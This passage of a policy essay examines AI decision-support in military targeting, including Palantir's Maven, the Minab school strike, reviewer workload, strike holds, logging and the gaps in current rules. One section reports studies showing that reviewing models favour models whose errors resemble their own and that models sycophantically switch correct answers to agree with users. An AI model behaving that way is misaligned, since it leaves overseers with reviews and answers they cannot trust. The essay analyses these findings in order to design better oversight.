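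This is a sensible use of software because most targeting software helps people find places to attack, and a tool that looks for reasons to leave a place out could counter some of the confirmation bias in a target folder. The open-source information could also provide separate evidence. However, Defense One reports that Maven generates targets partly from the DIA's databases. If the checking tool relies mainly on the same databases, it can find contradictions within the record but not an error repeated throughout it. No public account establishes whether anyone has since connected the official database to the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note.

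Maven also can't correct the official databases, as The Yeshiva World points out. If the new tool flags a school and an officer takes it off the list, the database will still label it a barracks, so it could reappear on the next list or on one that another command draws up without the tool. A flag would be more useful if it automatically sent the organisation responsible for the record a correction request with a deadline.

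Palantir and the Pentagon do not appear to have published how many errors the tools catch or how many false alarms they raise. It is also unclear who is responsible for catching errors. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, and that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract promises, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Even before Maven had these tools, some Central Command staff expected it to flag old intelligence, and they now have more reason to. The contract should therefore list the faults the tools look for, with a tested catch rate for each.

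This whole account warrants some caution. According to Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's report on the Minab strike inaccurate. Bloomberg is also the main source on the new tools.

### Fifty-nine flags and one reviewer

An invented example shows what staff would have to do with such a tool. A list has 1,000 targets, 10 of them bad. The checker catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

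10 × 0.90 = 9 correct flags

990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false flags

Staff receive about 59 flags, of which 9 are right. The other 85 per cent or so are false alarms, and someone who checks a dozen of these in a row may start dismissing flags unread. The flags are still well worth checking, because a flagged target has about a 15 per cent chance of being bad, compared with about 0.1 per cent for an unflagged one.

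Checking takes people. If ten reviewers work 12 hours a day for four days and look at every target, each target gets

10 × 12 × 4 × 60 / 1,000 = 28.8 minutes

Ten reviewers sharing the whole list would have 29 minutes for each target, and one reviewer would have 2.9. Central Command's civilian-harm team was roughly these sizes before and after the cuts, though no one asked it to review the whole list. A reviewer with 29 minutes can find a recent image, search a map and telephone someone who knows the town, but one with under three minutes can only read the summary at the front of the folder, which contains the error.

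The checker could help the single reviewer a great deal. If she looks only at the 59 flagged targets, she has about 49 minutes for each, so she can check them more thoroughly than the team of ten would have when working through the full list. But nobody then looks at the other 941 targets, one of which is bad.

These results depend on the checker catching 90 per cent of bad targets. Suppose that five of the ten errors are invisible in every source the checker can read, as the embassy's location was in Belgrade. The checker then catches 4.5 bad targets and misses 5.5. It raises 54 flags instead of 59, and staff could not tell from that number that it was missing more than half of the errors. They could find out only by testing the checker on old targets whose true use they had established in some other way.

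The time Maven saves in preparing target lists is too short to cover the review of each target. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that preparing a proposed target list took several hours in earlier conflicts but only minutes in the run-up to the attack on Iran. A command that saves those hours still needs about 480 hours of reviewers' work to give 1,000 targets 29 minutes each.

### Whether a second AI model is an independent check

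A cheaper option is to have one AI model review another's output. The reviewing model would never tire and could go through 1,000 folders in an afternoon. But if both models read the same folder, the second fails the test of separate evidence, even if a different company made it.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so chance would produce a match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder for another model to catch.

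The 60 per cent figure covers only cases in which both models were wrong, so it is not the chance that a second model misses what the first one missed. It does mean that agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right. An officer who sees two systems separately report "barracks" will probably feel reassured, but he shouldn't if they were trained on similar data and given the same file.

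In the example above, suppose that a second checker has the same error rates and misses half of whatever the first one misses. Together they catch 9.5 of the 10 bad targets instead of 9. If their false alarms are unrelated, these rise to

990 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) = 96.5

The reviewer now has to check about 106 flags instead of 59, and on average she finds only 0.5 more bad targets. Taking one new photograph of each flagged site would be a better use of that effort.

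A reviewing model may also be lenient. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Models also tend to agree with their users. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the user in 58 per cent of cases. Most of these changes were improvements, but in 15 per cent of all cases a model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In a study of 11 models published in Science in 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did.

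None of these researchers tested target review, and companies have since replaced many of the models. The results still suggest how to set up a reviewing model. An analyst who types "confirm that this is a barracks" has supplied the answer and encouraged the model to agree. She would learn more by giving it recent images and public listings, withholding the folder, and asking what the building is used for. A second program can then compare the reply with the official label and send every mismatch to a person. This setup provides something close to an independent check, because the model uses other evidence and has not been told which answer its users want. The same model that summarised the folder could do the review, as long as it starts without the earlier context.

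### A reviewer who can delay an attack

All the checks described so far produce information that a commander is free to disregard. When troops on the ground call in an attack, the controller and the aircrew can each abort it, as the helicopter crews did in Uruzgan. Nobody outside the command has comparable power to stop a strike on a deliberate target, although there is usually far more time to use it.

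A workable version would limit the reviewer to holding a target for 24 hours, or until someone had taken and examined a new image. A more senior officer outside the command could lift the hold by signing a statement of the reason for doing so. Once the hold ended, the commander would still decide whether to strike.

A reviewer with the power to delay a strike needs evidence from outside the target folder. With only the Minab folder, she would have seen a well-documented military site and let the strike proceed. She would also need protection from dismissal, since a defense secretary who can fire her at any time can discourage delays without forbidding them. A fixed term would help, as would a post in an organisation that the command does not run.

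A reviewer also has an incentive to hold too many targets if she would be blamed for a child's death but never for a lost target. If she holds 200 targets on the first night, her superiors will release them in a batch and pay less attention to the next hold. Counting how many of her holds turned out to be justified would give her and her superiors better evidence when they disagree.

### Records, and a pause after a disaster

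Researchers need a log to count holds and to answer most of their other questions about AI in targeting. Shabibi had no such log for the strikes in Somalia.

A useful log would record which outputs staff saw before a strike, which version of the software produced them, the date of the newest evidence, and who dismissed any flags. It would also record how long each person had the target's file open. Those times might have settled the dispute over whether Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on each name, though they can't show whether someone was reading the file while it was open.

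This is probably the easiest proposal to carry out, because large software platforms usually record much of what their users do. The main drawback is that lawyers and investigators could use the log against officers, who might respond by leaving folders open without reading them and putting fewer doubts in writing. An office outside the command, such as the inspector general's, should keep the log, because after Minab the command that approved the target also kept the report about it.

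In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson objects that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would have come too late to protect the school in Minab, but it might have protected others, since officials knew within days that old information was to blame.

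A complete halt would be a lot to ask in the middle of a war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A pause limited to the kind of target where a strike had just gone wrong would disrupt operations much less. In this case it would have covered fixed sites with old evidence, while launchers, ships and aircraft that someone had seen that day would have stayed on the target list.

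### What delay costs

Officials who favour speed have a serious argument, because an opening attack aims to destroy air defences, missiles and headquarters before the enemy can use them. A missile battery that survives because someone is waiting for a photograph may fire at a crowded base or a city that evening. Even a fixed target such as a barracks can lose its value in a day, because soldiers leave once the bombing starts. Hegseth made a broader case for speed in a January 2026 strategy memorandum, which treated adopting AI too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning software that does not behave quite as its users intend.

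The harm from delay depends on how many targets have to wait. In the example with 59 flags, strikes on the other 941 targets go ahead on time. About 50 of the flagged targets are valid. If one in ten of those loses its value during a day's delay, the commander loses 5 targets out of 1,000 and avoids attacking 9 places that were never military. That loss would be well worth accepting if the 5 targets were barracks, but it might not be if they were missile batteries, so the commander should be able to ask for an immediate override for missile batteries.

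Wartime delay also results partly from failing to recheck targets in peacetime. The United States had been building target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and an analyst who rechecked ten fixed sites each working day would get through about 2,500 a year. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings in 2026 had to choose between speed and accuracy only because nobody had done this routine work earlier.

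The argument that review takes too long is strongest for dynamic targets. An air controller whose troops are under fire can't wait for a reviewer in another country, and making him wait would eventually get some of them killed. For those attacks, a current map of protected sites in the aircraft would help more than holding the strike for review. The Kunduz crew had no such map, though they had over an hour to check one.

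Secure computing is another, less obvious limit. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges because the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. Rechecking every target against new images each day would compete for the same machines as finding new targets.

### What the rules require of decision-support software

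The best-known American rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive covers weapons, so software that proposes a building as a target to an officer, who then orders a missile strike, does not need that review.

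The ethical principles the department adopted in 2020 cover all its AI. They call for systems to be traceable, with data sources and methods that people can audit, but do not require anyone to record which outputs informed a strike. The department's Law of War Manual states that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons", as *Banner and Backbone* notes. An officer therefore can't blame Maven, but that principle does not set a minimum time for review or a maximum age for evidence.

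In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. That status usually also brings formal testing, which would be a natural time to measure how many outdated records the checking tools catch. However, Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's operational test office by about half in 2025. Meanwhile, Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September.

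Congress has not yet settled the annual defence policy bill. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The Senate's version, S. 4784, had not reached a floor vote after an attempt to limit debate failed. According to official summaries, both bills set policy on artificial intelligence, which covers much more than targeting. One analyst expects the final bill to slip to early 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so members would then have to start again, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Anyone who wants a rule on decision support would have another chance to write one.

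America's allies are buying the same software. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025, and on 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million, according to Weeks (2026) in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use include traceability and human responsibility, with about a sentence on each. The British defence ministry's 2024 directive is more detailed. It applies to decision support as well as weapons and requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI risks. Both documents are mainly about how to govern AI systems, and neither specifies how recent a photograph used in targeting must be.

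International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) reports that Russian objections in Geneva on 21 November 2026 blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty, which more than 100 states had pushed for. The conference agreed only to keep working "by consensus" on a text that may carry no legal obligations, with a time horizon of 2028. Even a strong treaty based on the UN definition would probably not have covered Maven.

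Wider international statements on military AI are voluntary. The Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 asks states to train the people who use such systems, partly to reduce automation bias. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

An older rule may allow more independent challenge. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful, and the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree on whether decision-support software falls under Article 36. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar, has argued that such software should be reviewed because it shapes decisions to attack. Before the software reached a targeting cell, reviewers could ask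 for evidence of how it handles outdated records. They would have to repeat the review whenever a new model replaced the one they had tested.
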